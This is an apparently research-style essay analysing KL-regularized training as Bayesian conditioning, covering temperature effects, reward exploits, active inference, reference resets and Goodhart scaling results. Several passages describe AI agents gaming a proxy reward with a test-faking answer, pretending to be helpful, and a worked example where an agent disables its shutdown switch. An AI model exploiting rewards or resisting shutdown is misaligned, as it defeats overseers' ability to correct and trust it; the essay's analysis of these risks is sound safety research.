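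A KL penalty may help, since a model that has to stay close to the pretrained one can't easily lose its ability to make general predictions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, if Korbak's result holds in practice, the penalty would be an effective way to ensure that the hypothesis is true. That seems too strong, because Korbak's result concerns how often each output appears, while Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the hypothesis is about how a model generalizes. A predictor and a reward-seeking agent could produce the same outputs equally often throughout training, then behave differently in a new situation.

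The reward also has to correspond to a condition. Their simplest case is a reward of 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't. They write that maximizing this reward amounts to conditioning on the picture containing a cat, but this is true of the posterior policy only at low temperatures. If 1% of the base model's pictures contain a cat, 2.7% of the posterior policy's pictures do at β = 1, and 99.6% do at β = 0.1.

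For less clear-cut properties, they suggest asking a person how likely an output is to have the property and using the logarithm of the answer as the reward. At β = 1 the exponential undoes the logarithm, so each output's weight is exactly the person's estimate. Suppose a reviewer estimates that answer A has a 50% chance of being good, B 80% and C, mistakenly, 99%. The posterior policy then gives C 0.019% of the time, less than twice its base probability. With the original scores at the same temperature, it gives C 41% of the time. Both policies are posteriors with the same prior, so the difference comes entirely from the design of the reward.

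Developers also need to know which condition they have imposed. A reward for helpfulness might select for "this is a very helpful AI" or for "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", since both would score well. Conditions also apply only to what the model can observe. A camera in a vault can show a diamond when the diamond is there, or when a thief has taken it and put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, conditioning on passed tests does not exclude answer C, which only fakes passing them.

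Hubinger and colleagues worry most about models that predict the output of other AI systems. If a model infers that a brilliant piece of research probably came from a hostile AI, it will write what that AI would have written, and a more accurate predictor would do this better. So even if the hypothesis is true, the safety of an exact posterior depends on whether the prior really is a predictor and whether the condition picks out trustworthy authors.

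### Active inference and expected free energy

Active inference comes from the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed as a general account of living things. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. After each observation, the agent adjusts its beliefs to reduce *variational free energy*, which is low when the beliefs explain the observation well and stay close to its previous beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents such agents as an alternative to utility maximizers, but it bases this case on the limited computing power of real agents, not on safety.

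To choose a plan, the agent estimates each plan's *expected free energy* and favors plans with low values. This quantity, as *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains, combines a drive to achieve preferred outcomes with a drive to reduce uncertainty. For a plan a it is

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\log g(o)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,q(s\mid a))\big]$$

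where o is a future observation, s is the hidden state and q stands for the agent's beliefs. The *preference distribution*, g, gives high probability to the observations that the agent should seek, and the first term is small when a plan leads to them. The second term is the expected information gain, the average amount by which the observations will change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth log 2, or about 0.69 nats. To settle such a question, the agent will therefore put up with an observation that is up to half as probable under g.

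The preference distribution g specifies the agent's whole goal. One way to derive g from a reward r is to make it proportional to exp(r/β). In the three-answer question at β = 5, this gives the same distribution as Wentworth's M, which assigns C a probability of 73%. The agent has nothing to learn, so the information gain is zero, and the expected free energies are 2.11 for A, 1.91 for B and 0.31 for C.

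An agent that always takes the plan with the lowest G gives C every time. If it chooses plans with probability proportional to exp(−G), it behaves exactly like the posterior policy with a uniform base policy. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compute such probabilities for whole plans and then take the action with the highest total probability, so an agent of that design would always give C.

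Some engineers see the absence of a reward function as an advantage. According to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), putting preferences inside the agent's model "avoids a separate reward-design layer". But someone still has to choose the preference distribution, which determines what the agent pursues. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify this distribution. They tested four versions in a simple grid navigation task. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall, but learned less about how their environment worked. Other researchers often skip the design step by treating the environment's ordinary reward signal as the agent's preferred observation.

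Active inference can also reproduce reward maximization exactly. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that this happens when the preference distribution covers only the trajectories with the highest reward and the agent knows how its environment works. For plans of more than one step, the agent is guaranteed to choose the best action in every situation only if it uses a recursive version of the planning method.

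Active inference and control as inference are closely related. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the difference between them to where each puts the goal. Control as inference adds an optimality variable to an otherwise accurate model of the world. Active inference changes the model itself so that it "preferentially predicts desired outcomes" (*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*). This change gives active inference its information term, whereas control as inference explores by acting randomly. When Millidge and colleagues moved the goal from the prior to the likelihood, the information term disappeared and the objective became that of control as inference in a fully observed world.

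The information term makes an agent better at exploring, but that doesn't make it a milder optimizer. *Spotlight Talk 1*, from a 2024 NeurIPS workshop on neuroscience and AI, argued that minimizing expected free energy approximates the best possible reinforcement learning policy for an agent that is uncertain about its environment. If the reward is wrong, pursuing it more competently doesn't make the agent safer.

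### An "inherently safer" design

In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) argues that reward maximizers tend to game an imperfect reward, while active inference agents are naturally averse to risk because they try to avoid surprise. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) Wen also argues that active inference agents look for more information when their evidence is weak.

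Wen's design adds language models, so that agents write down their beliefs, predictions and preferences in ordinary language that people can inspect. The agents form a hierarchy with human values at the top. Preferences pass down the hierarchy, and errors at lower levels should not spread without approval from above.

Whether an aversion to surprise is safe depends on what surprises the agent. Expected free energy measures surprise against the preference distribution, and in the three-answer question, the ordinary answer A is the most surprising under g and the exploit is the least. A short program that prints the expected results would satisfy one of Wen's sample preferences, which is to keep the solution simple while "satisfying all test cases".

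Readable preferences and a chain of approval might help people catch such a mistake, but neither depends on active inference, since a developer could also give a reinforcement learning agent a written goal and a supervisor. Wen counts the explicit separation of beliefs from preferences as an advantage over typical reinforcement learning systems, but that separation comes from the architecture of Wen's design. Millidge and colleagues find that standard active inference blends the two, while control as inference keeps them apart.

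Wen proposes experiments but reports none. Wen also acknowledges that research on how language models work internally casts doubt on the assumption that natural language makes these models transparent. Wen expects the agents to develop strategies for managing resources and preserving themselves, and relies on readable preferences and audits to limit those strategies.

### Copying the way people act

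Jeff Beck, a proponent of the free energy principle, suggested a different route to safety in the comments on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Developers would record how often each combination of action and outcome occurs when people make decisions in some area, then train an agent to reproduce those frequencies. This agent should act something like an average human decision-maker. They would then train a second agent to bring about good outcomes more often while taking each action as often overall as the first agent does, so that it does nothing drastic.

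The first agent would be about as safe as the people it copies. Its mildness would come from their behavior, which serves as the preference distribution. The limit on the second agent is weaker than it looks, because it restricts how often the agent takes each action overall, but not when. Suppose two investors each buy on half of all days and sell on the other half. If only one of them knows tomorrow's prices, that investor will soon be much richer, even though both have the same action frequencies.

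Byrnes doubted that developers could collect the frequencies. Many human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about, and some of the outcomes people most want from advanced AI, such as new inventions, have never happened. Beck had already acknowledged that some outcomes might be out of reach, and suggested exploring in small steps to find out which ones can be reached.

Byrnes then asked whether the same program could count as either kind of agent, depending on how one looks at it. Beck replied that, with a suitable reward function and inference algorithm, one can map each kind onto the other. He considers the free energy approach more convenient when designers have observed behavior but don't know the reward behind it. That may be a good reason to use it, but the mapping means that a reinforcement learning agent with the matching reward would behave the same way and be just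 as safe.

*Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* gives a broader reason to distrust safety arguments that start from the principle. The principle applies equally to bacteria and human brains, and Byrnes notes that even its proponents regard it as a tautology. Something that is true of every organism by definition can't show that one AI design is safer than another. Active inference proposes a specific way of planning, so this objection doesn't refute it. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov maintains that none of Byrnes's criticisms is both valid and strong.

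Byrnes's objection to mixing goals with predictions does apply to active inference. What people want can differ from what they expect. Goals and predictions also require different kinds of learning, because an agent can correct a wrong prediction using what actually happened, but after it acts, nothing shows it what the best action would have been. Byrnes thinks the way to avoid wishful thinking is to keep plans and desires separate from beliefs and update them differently. This separation also matters for safety because people who supervise an agent need to know what it really expects to happen.

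### Would an active inference agent resist shutdown?

Leventov claims less for active inference than Wen does. He thinks it differs deeply from utility maximization but does not prevent *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. He writes that this could be just as bad for people as the behavior of a typical utility maximizer.

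A small calculation mostly supports him. Suppose an agent will observe either "task done" or "task not done", and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. The agent can leave the switch alone, or disable it and be certain of finishing. When observations reveal the state of the world exactly, expected free energy reduces to the KL divergence of the predicted observations from g.

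| Preferred probability of "task done" | G if it leaves the switch alone | G if it disables the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.144 | 0.010 | Disables it |
| 90% | 0 | 0.105 | Leaves it alone |

A plain maximizer with log g as its reward would disable the switch in both cases. The form of the objective therefore matters here, because once the predicted outcomes match g, the agent gains nothing by making success more certain. Designers get this benefit only if the preference distribution they choose assigns enough probability to the outcome shutdown would produce. Even the agent in the second row would disable the switch if the chance of shutdown rose above about 26%. That agent also isn't cautious in the ordinary sense, since with no switch to worry about, it would choose a plan that fails one time in ten over a plan that always succeeds.

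## What happens as the temperature falls?

The posterior policy rarely gave the exploit in the three-answer question, but most of those calculations used β = 5. At β = 0.5, the same base policy and rewards produce an agent that gives the exploit 99.98% of the time. Both agents do exact Bayesian inference, so the first agent's low exploit rate depended on the value of β.

### Bayes' rule does not choose β

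β is part of the likelihood, so somebody has to pick it before applying Bayes' rule. In ordinary statistics, data can reveal a bad pick. An engineer who assumes that a thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree will notice if its readings scatter by two degrees. This can't happen with β, because nobody observes the optimality variable. Both exp(r/5) and exp(r/0.5) are legitimate definitions of "did well", and each leads to a correct posterior. Karwowski and Douglas accordingly let the inverse temperature, 1/β, be any positive number.

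*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) describes β as the coefficient that sets the trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Choosing β is a decision about what the designer wants, which the agent's evidence can't determine.

β is also hard to interpret. Dymetman writes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that it "has no transparent meaning", and gives the example of a developer who wants 90% of a model's outputs to pass a yes-or-no test. The developer needs β = 0.23 if the base policy passes 10% of the time, 0.45 if it passes half the time, and an infinite β if it passes 90% of the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target pass rate and working out β from it.

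Language models have another setting called temperature, which users adjust when generating text. This *sampling temperature*, T, raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, so a low T favors whatever is already likely. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 for the posterior policy at β = 5 makes C rarer, from one answer in 1,700 to one in about 2.3 million, whereas lowering β makes C more common.

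### The three answers at four temperatures

| β | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value | KL from base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.06% | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 15.3% | 0.84% | 1.23 | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 45.4% | 13.7% | 40.9% | 4.82 | −3.36 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 10.00 | −10.00 | 9.21 |

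Mean true value peaks at about 1.115, near β = 3.7. By β = 2 it has fallen below the base policy's, although the agent still gives C less than 1% of the time. Mean proxy reward never falls as β decreases, because its rate of change with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward, which can't be negative. A developer who watched only the proxy would see improvement at every step down the table.

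The change is also sudden. Going from β = 5 to β = 2 divides the temperature by 2.5 and raises C's share from 0.06% to 0.84%. Dividing by 2.5 again, to β = 0.8, raises it to 86%. To see why, we can take the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so that Z cancels, and then take logarithms:

$$\log\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi(A)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(C)}{\pi_0(A)} + \frac{r(C)-r(A)}{\beta} = -9.1 + \frac{9}{\beta}$$

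The first term is C's disadvantage under the base policy, which is 9.1 nats at every temperature. The second is the advantage C gets from the reward, which doubles each time β halves. It is 1.8 nats at β = 5, 4.5 at β = 2, 9 at β = 1 and 18 at β = 0.5. A is more likely than C until the two terms become equal at β = 0.99. C soon dominates as β falls further, because the odds are the exponential of the difference between the terms. The odds are about 100 to 1 in favor of A at β = 2 and about 7,300 to 1 in favor of C at β = 0.5. Most of the change happens in a narrow range, with C's share rising from 10% to 90% as β falls from 1.26 to 0.77.

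Dymetman's values of β come from the same equation. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the reward adds 1/β to the log odds of passing, so 1/β must equal the log of the target odds minus the log of the base policy's odds. Raising the odds from 1:9 to 9:1 takes 4.4 nats, so β is 1/4.4, or 0.23.

A tester can therefore infer little from results at one temperature about behavior at a slightly lower one without knowing the handicap and the reward gap. These are the hardest numbers to know for an exploit that nobody has found yet.

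### The zero-temperature limit

Let r\* be the highest reward among the answers that the base policy can produce, and let M be the set of answers that earn it. Dividing the top and bottom of the posterior by exp(r\*/β) changes nothing and gives

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{-(r^*-r(x))/\beta}}{\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{-(r^*-r(y))/\beta}}$$

For an answer in M, the exponent is zero, so the exponential is 1 at every temperature. For any other answer, r\* − r(x) is positive, so the exponential shrinks to zero as β does. Only the answers in M are left in the sum, which approaches their total base probability, π₀(M). So

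$$\pi(x) \to \begin{cases}\pi_0(x)/\pi_0(M) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The argument also works for infinitely many answers, because each term in the sum is at most π₀(y), and the values π₀(y) add up to one.

If a single answer has the highest reward, as C does, it gets all the probability and the agent becomes a plain reward maximizer. The base policy's only remaining effect is to rule out answers to which it gives a probability of exactly zero, and language models normally give every possible text some probability.

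If several answers tie for the highest reward, the base policy still determines how often the agent chooses each. Suppose a second exploit, D, also earns 10 and has a base probability of 0.0003. In the limit, the agent chooses D 75% of the time and C 25%, the same 3-to-1 ratio as before training. An agent that chooses only in proportion to exp(r/β) would choose them equally often, as Karwowski and Douglas prove for actions of equal value.

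The tie has to be exact. If D earns 9.99 instead of 10, its share is still 73% at β = 0.1, but it drops to 52% at β = 0.01 and 0.01% at β = 0.001. Learned reward models give scores with many decimal places, so exact ties between different texts should be rare, and the limit usually puts all the probability on a single text. Ties are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that with a yes-or-no reward, the limit is the base policy conditioned on success, because every success ties for the maximum. Suppose B and C pass a test and A fails. The posterior passes 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.1, so, as with the cat pictures, it gets close to the limit only at low temperatures. C's share never rises above 0.1%, however low β goes, so replacing the scores with a pass mark turns an agent that always exploits into one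 that almost never does.

The theorem depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence of the conditioned base policy from the posterior is minus the log of the posterior's pass rate, and it falls to zero as β does. The divergence in the other direction is infinite at every β above zero, because the posterior sometimes gives A and the conditioned base policy never does. A developer therefore can't train a model by minimizing its KL divergence from the conditioned base policy, which is infinite for any model with any chance of failing. Training with a very small β may not produce the conditioned base policy either, because real models often end up producing only a few successful outputs.

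A very small β also differs from β = 0. At zero the objective is the pass rate, so "always B", "always C" and every mixture of the two score 1. Any positive β breaks this tie by penalizing distance from the base policy. The conditioned base policy is 2.3 nats away, the minimum for any policy that always passes, while "always C" is 9.2 nats away.

The limit may also not exist, because some rewards have no maximum. Suppose a text with n compliments earns a reward of 1 − 1/n, and each extra compliment halves the text's base probability. Adding a compliment always raises the reward slightly, so there is no best text. The most likely number of compliments is about 12 at β = 0.01 and about 120 at β = 0.0001, and it keeps growing as β falls.

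### Larger rewards and longer tasks

The posterior depends on the reward and the temperature only through r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. If a developer scores answers out of 100 instead of out of 10 and leaves β at 5, C's share rises from 0.06% to 99.98%.

Designers make choices like this whenever they assign points. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for correct formatting. They set β to 0.05 in their runs with a KL penalty. At that temperature, the posterior multiplies the weight of a correct answer by e⁴⁰ and the weight of a perfectly formatted one by e⁶⁰, so the formatting reward in effect has a lower temperature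 than the reward for correctness.

Some training methods rescale the reward. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. If 8 of the 16 are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a correct response scores 2 points more than an incorrect one. If 15 are correct, the gap is 4.1 points. The designer's choice of reward units no longer matters, but the effective temperature for a prompt changes as the model improves, even though β stays the same. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant that leaves out the division.

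Longer tasks can have the same effect as lowering the temperature, because the exponent contains total reward. Suppose the agent picks one of the three approaches and must use it for ten questions. The total rewards are then 10, 20 and 100, but the base probabilities are unchanged because the agent chooses only once. At β = 5 it therefore behaves like the single-question agent at β = 0.5 and almost always exploits.

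If the agent instead makes a fresh choice for each question, the length of the task doesn't change the temperature. Each exploit adds 10 points but is also weighted by its own base probability of 0.0001, so the posterior for each question is the one for β = 5. The multi-step objective in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) works this way, with one fixed temperature and a KL penalty at every step. A longer task only gives the agent more chances to exploit. Over 1,000 questions, it has a 45% chance of giving C at least once, compared with about 10% for the base policy.

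Most long tasks probably fall between these cases. Once a language model has started a task in an unusual way, the base policy may be quite likely to continue in the same way. The agent then incurs most of the penalty at the beginning but receives reward throughout.

In standard language-model training, length often has the opposite effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model usually scores the finished response once, while the KL penalty is spread across its *tokens*, the words and word pieces the model produces one at a time. Suppose an exploit earns 9 points more than an ordinary response but needs a run of tokens that are each half as likely as the ordinary ones. At β = 1, the exploit is more probable than the ordinary response only if the run is at most 12 tokens long. A fixed β therefore suppresses long exploits more than short ones when the score comes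 only at the end.

### Conditioning again on the same success

An agent can also use its posterior as the prior for another round. Each round multiplies the weights by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

$$\pi_k(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp(k\,r(x)/\beta)$$

Applying the update k times in succession at temperature β gives the posterior for a temperature of β/k. For example, five updates at β = 5 give the same policy as one update at β = 1.

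| Updates at β = 5 | Equivalent β | Share of C | KL from previous policy | KL from original base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.06% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.0% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1 | 40.9% | 0.31 | 3.13 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 79.9% | 0.32 | 6.88 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.98% | 0.0007 | 9.21 |

Each of the ten updates moves the policy at most about a third of a nat from the previous one, and the last moves it almost zero. Someone who checked only these distances would see small, apparently well-behaved steps, even though the agent went from giving the exploit once in 10,000 answers to giving it almost every time.

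A statistician would object that this counts the same evidence ten times. Repeated updating is correct when each update uses new, independent evidence, but here the agent assumes the same success each time.

Karwowski and Douglas extend the result to tasks with many steps. They prove that in a deterministic environment, k rounds of conditioning an agent on its own behavior are equivalent to conditioning once at k times the inverse temperature. In the mountain race, the runner's chance of taking the ridge is 40% after one round, 47% after two, 68% after five and 90% after ten. The reward is accurate in this example, so lowering the temperature makes the runner better.

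The equivalence fails if the environment is random. In Karwowski and Douglas's counterexample, an agent chooses between two actions. Each leads either to a good state, where the agent succeeds with probability 2/3, or to a poor one, where it succeeds with probability 1/3. Action 1 reaches the good state a quarter of the time and action 2 reaches it half the time, so the overall chance of success is 5/12 for action 1 and 1/2 for action 2. The base policy picks each action equally often.

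Conditioning twice squares each action's overall chance of success. The ratio becomes 25 to 36, so the agent takes action 1 with probability 25/61, or 41.0%. Doubling the inverse temperature squares the chance of success within each state before averaging over states, which gives a ratio of 7 to 10 and a probability of 7/17, or 41.2%.

If the agent keeps conditioning on its own behavior, that tiny difference grows until the agent stops taking action 1. An agent that conditions only once still takes action 1 a third of the time as β falls toward zero, because at very low temperatures only runs that reach the good state carry any weight, and a third of the base policy's runs that reach that state begin with action 1.

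Karwowski and Douglas also show that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy if the base policy gives every action some probability. In a random environment, "optimal" means having the highest chance of the invented success, which isn't always the same as having the highest average reward. When the choice is between a sure 3 and a 10% chance of 10, one round of conditioning at β = 1 favors the gamble by 110 to 1, and a second raises the ratio to about 12,000 to 1.

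### Resetting the reference model

Some recent training recipes do something very similar to repeated conditioning. In language-model training, researchers call the base policy in the KL penalty the *reference policy*. A *reference reset* replaces it partway through training with a copy of the current model. The penalty then measures distance from that copy, so it no longer applies to changes the model has already made.

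If every stage of training reaches its posterior, the inverse temperatures add up:

$$\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{effective}}} = \frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\beta_k}$$

Ackermann and colleagues show that k stages at the same β have the same optimum as a single run at β/k. To finish at β = 5 after five stages, a developer therefore has to use β = 25 in each.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA used resets to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They found that the KL term could come to dominate the training objective, making the model's updates smaller and smaller. They reset the reference policy and the internal state of the training algorithm when test scores fell or stopped improving, or when the KL divergence suddenly rose. In one case, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, and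 a reset allowed them to recover.

Liu and colleagues set the temperature, β, to 0.0001. Even before GRPO's rescaling, a one-point reward at that temperature multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the exact posterior was practically at the zero-temperature limit from the start. Resets could hardly make the target any colder, so their benefits must have come from how training proceeds. Liu and colleagues scored most tasks with programs that check answers, which they consider less open to exploitation than a learned reward model. But if a developer relies on the KL penalty to keep an agent mild, a sudden rise in KL divergence is a warning, and a reset removes it by moving the point from which the divergence is measured.

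Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence more directly. They trained a billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts using a learned proxy reward, and treated a larger reward model as the true standard. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. Another used β = 0.06 without resets, which should have the same optimum as five of the first run's 200-step stages. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, much as the formula predicts, but the run with resets scored significantly higher under the larger reward model.

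They also tried lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference, which gave each stage the same target as with resets. This did better than a fixed β, but not as well as resetting. Their explanation is that training long enough between resets leads the model to regions where small parameter changes barely affect the reward, and the proxy is more accurate there. The proxy's errors shrank toward the end of each stage, which fits this explanation. With resets, the billion-parameter model's summaries beat reference summaries 78% of the time, up from 62% for standard training with a tuned penalty. Two of the three other models they tested also improved, and the third stayed about the same.

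These results support resets as a training technique, but resets don't change the target. If the three-answer agent reached its posterior at every stage, it would still give C 99.98% of the time after ten stages at β = 5.

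## Does the posterior policy still exploit a wrong reward?

Exact inference finds the correct posterior for whatever reward it is given. If the reward for an exploit is too high, the correct posterior gives the exploit too much probability, and more accurate inference won't reveal the mistake.

### The exponential applies to the error as well

We can write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, r(x) = v(x) + ε(x). The posterior policy is then

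$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp(v(x)/\beta)\,\exp(\varepsilon(x)/\beta)$$

Without the last factor, this would be the posterior for the true value, which is what the designers want. In the three-answer question, the error is 20 for C and zero for A and B, so the last factor multiplies C's odds against A by about 55 at β = 5 and by about 485 million at β = 1. An error that is the same for every answer cancels, so only differences in error do harm. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, makes the same point for pairs of images. If two images are equally likely under the base policy and the proxy prefers the worse one, the posterior policy produces the worse one more often.

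As with a badly chosen β, the agent can't detect the error from its evidence, because the proxy reward defines what counts as success. Drawing more samples or approximating the posterior better brings the agent closer to the distorted target.

Lowering the temperature can still help for a while. As 1/β rises, the average true value changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r, v)$$

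where the covariance is positive if the answers that score higher tend to be better. In the three-answer question it is positive at first, because B beats A on both measures. It reaches zero near β = 3.7, where true value peaks, even though the agent then gives C only about once in 900 answers.

The error is also hard to notice in advance. It averages 0.002 points over the base policy's answers, and a developer who checked 1,000 of those answers would have a 90% chance of finding no error.

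### Over-optimization curves

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward, or *gold reward*. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

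They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

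The constants depend on the size and training data of the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence where it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

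Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the model earned more proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but its gold reward at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. A penalty of the right size could therefore prevent a decline, but choosing the size requires some knowledge of the gold reward. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

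Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Picking responses with high proxy scores then selects for gold reward and noise equally, so gold reward keeps rising by half a point for each extra point of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

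The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

Later work has mostly found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model with another one grading its answers. It tested KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and no penalty at all, and scores from a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case.

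A KL penalty can even make results worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies tasks in which an automatic check accepts some cheating answers along with the correct ones. A strong KL penalty pulls the model toward the base policy's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if training would reach a worse mix without it. In one setting, training was already making cheating rarer, and raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

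Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, came closer to testing the posterior policy itself. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and drew 8,192 responses from the base policy for each of 128 test prompts. They then reweighted these responses by exp(r/β), without training a policy at all. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

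$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The formula comes from a simple selection problem. The best of N normally distributed scores grows roughly as the square root of log N, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses. Once K passes about log M, moving further from the base policy can't add anything that the data support. Improvement from data is also slow, since doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power.

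The peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely for both best-of-n and the reweighted responses, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. This is good evidence about common errors but weaker for rare ones. An exploit that the base policy produces once in 10,000 tries would be missing from 44% of pools of 8,192 responses, whereas the exact posterior always gives it some probability.

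### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what a KL penalty can guarantee when the reward contains errors. The answer depends largely on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. A random quantity X is *heavy-tailed* if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

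In words, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

The tail matters because KL divergence grows only logarithmically with an event's rarity. Raising the probability of an event from p to a small q adds about q·log(q/p) nats to the KL divergence. If the event has reward x, the average reward rises by about q·x. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than x, so the reward gained per nat grows without limit as outputs become more extreme.

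Suppose that under the base policy, the probability of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so the average proxy reward is 1.5, and that an agent copies this policy except that it makes rewards above some threshold more common.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, base policy | Chance, new policy | Mean proxy reward | KL from base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
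| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 16.5 | 0.00003 |

The proxy reward is eleven times the base policy's in every row, while the KL divergence falls toward zero. If the chance in the third column shrinks a little more slowly, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the divergence still approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, including rewards for whole texts from a language model. Such an agent behaves like the base policy almost all the time, so if true value is light-tailed, the agent achieves no more of it than the base policy does. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

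The theorem shows that some policies score extremely well and achieve nothing. Kwa and colleagues say that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the training process determines which kind a developer gets. The theorem is not about the posterior policy, which doesn't exist here because a heavy-tailed reward makes the normalizing constant Z infinite at every temperature.

In practice there are finitely many texts of a given length, so rewards have a maximum and the posterior exists. Suppose the error follows the distribution above but stops at 1,000, and the true value is independent of it and normal with variance 1. The exponential of the reward then factors into one term for value and one for error, so the posterior policy raises average true value by 1/β regardless of the error. At β = 5 the gain is 0.2 points, but the KL divergence is about 24 nats. Developers often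 adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. A target of 0.15 nats would require β of about 56, which raises average true value by only 0.02 because nearly all the divergence comes from the error.

Light-tailed error gives the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the posterior's average true value grows without limit as β falls. Optimizing harder is therefore safe when light-tailed error is the only problem.

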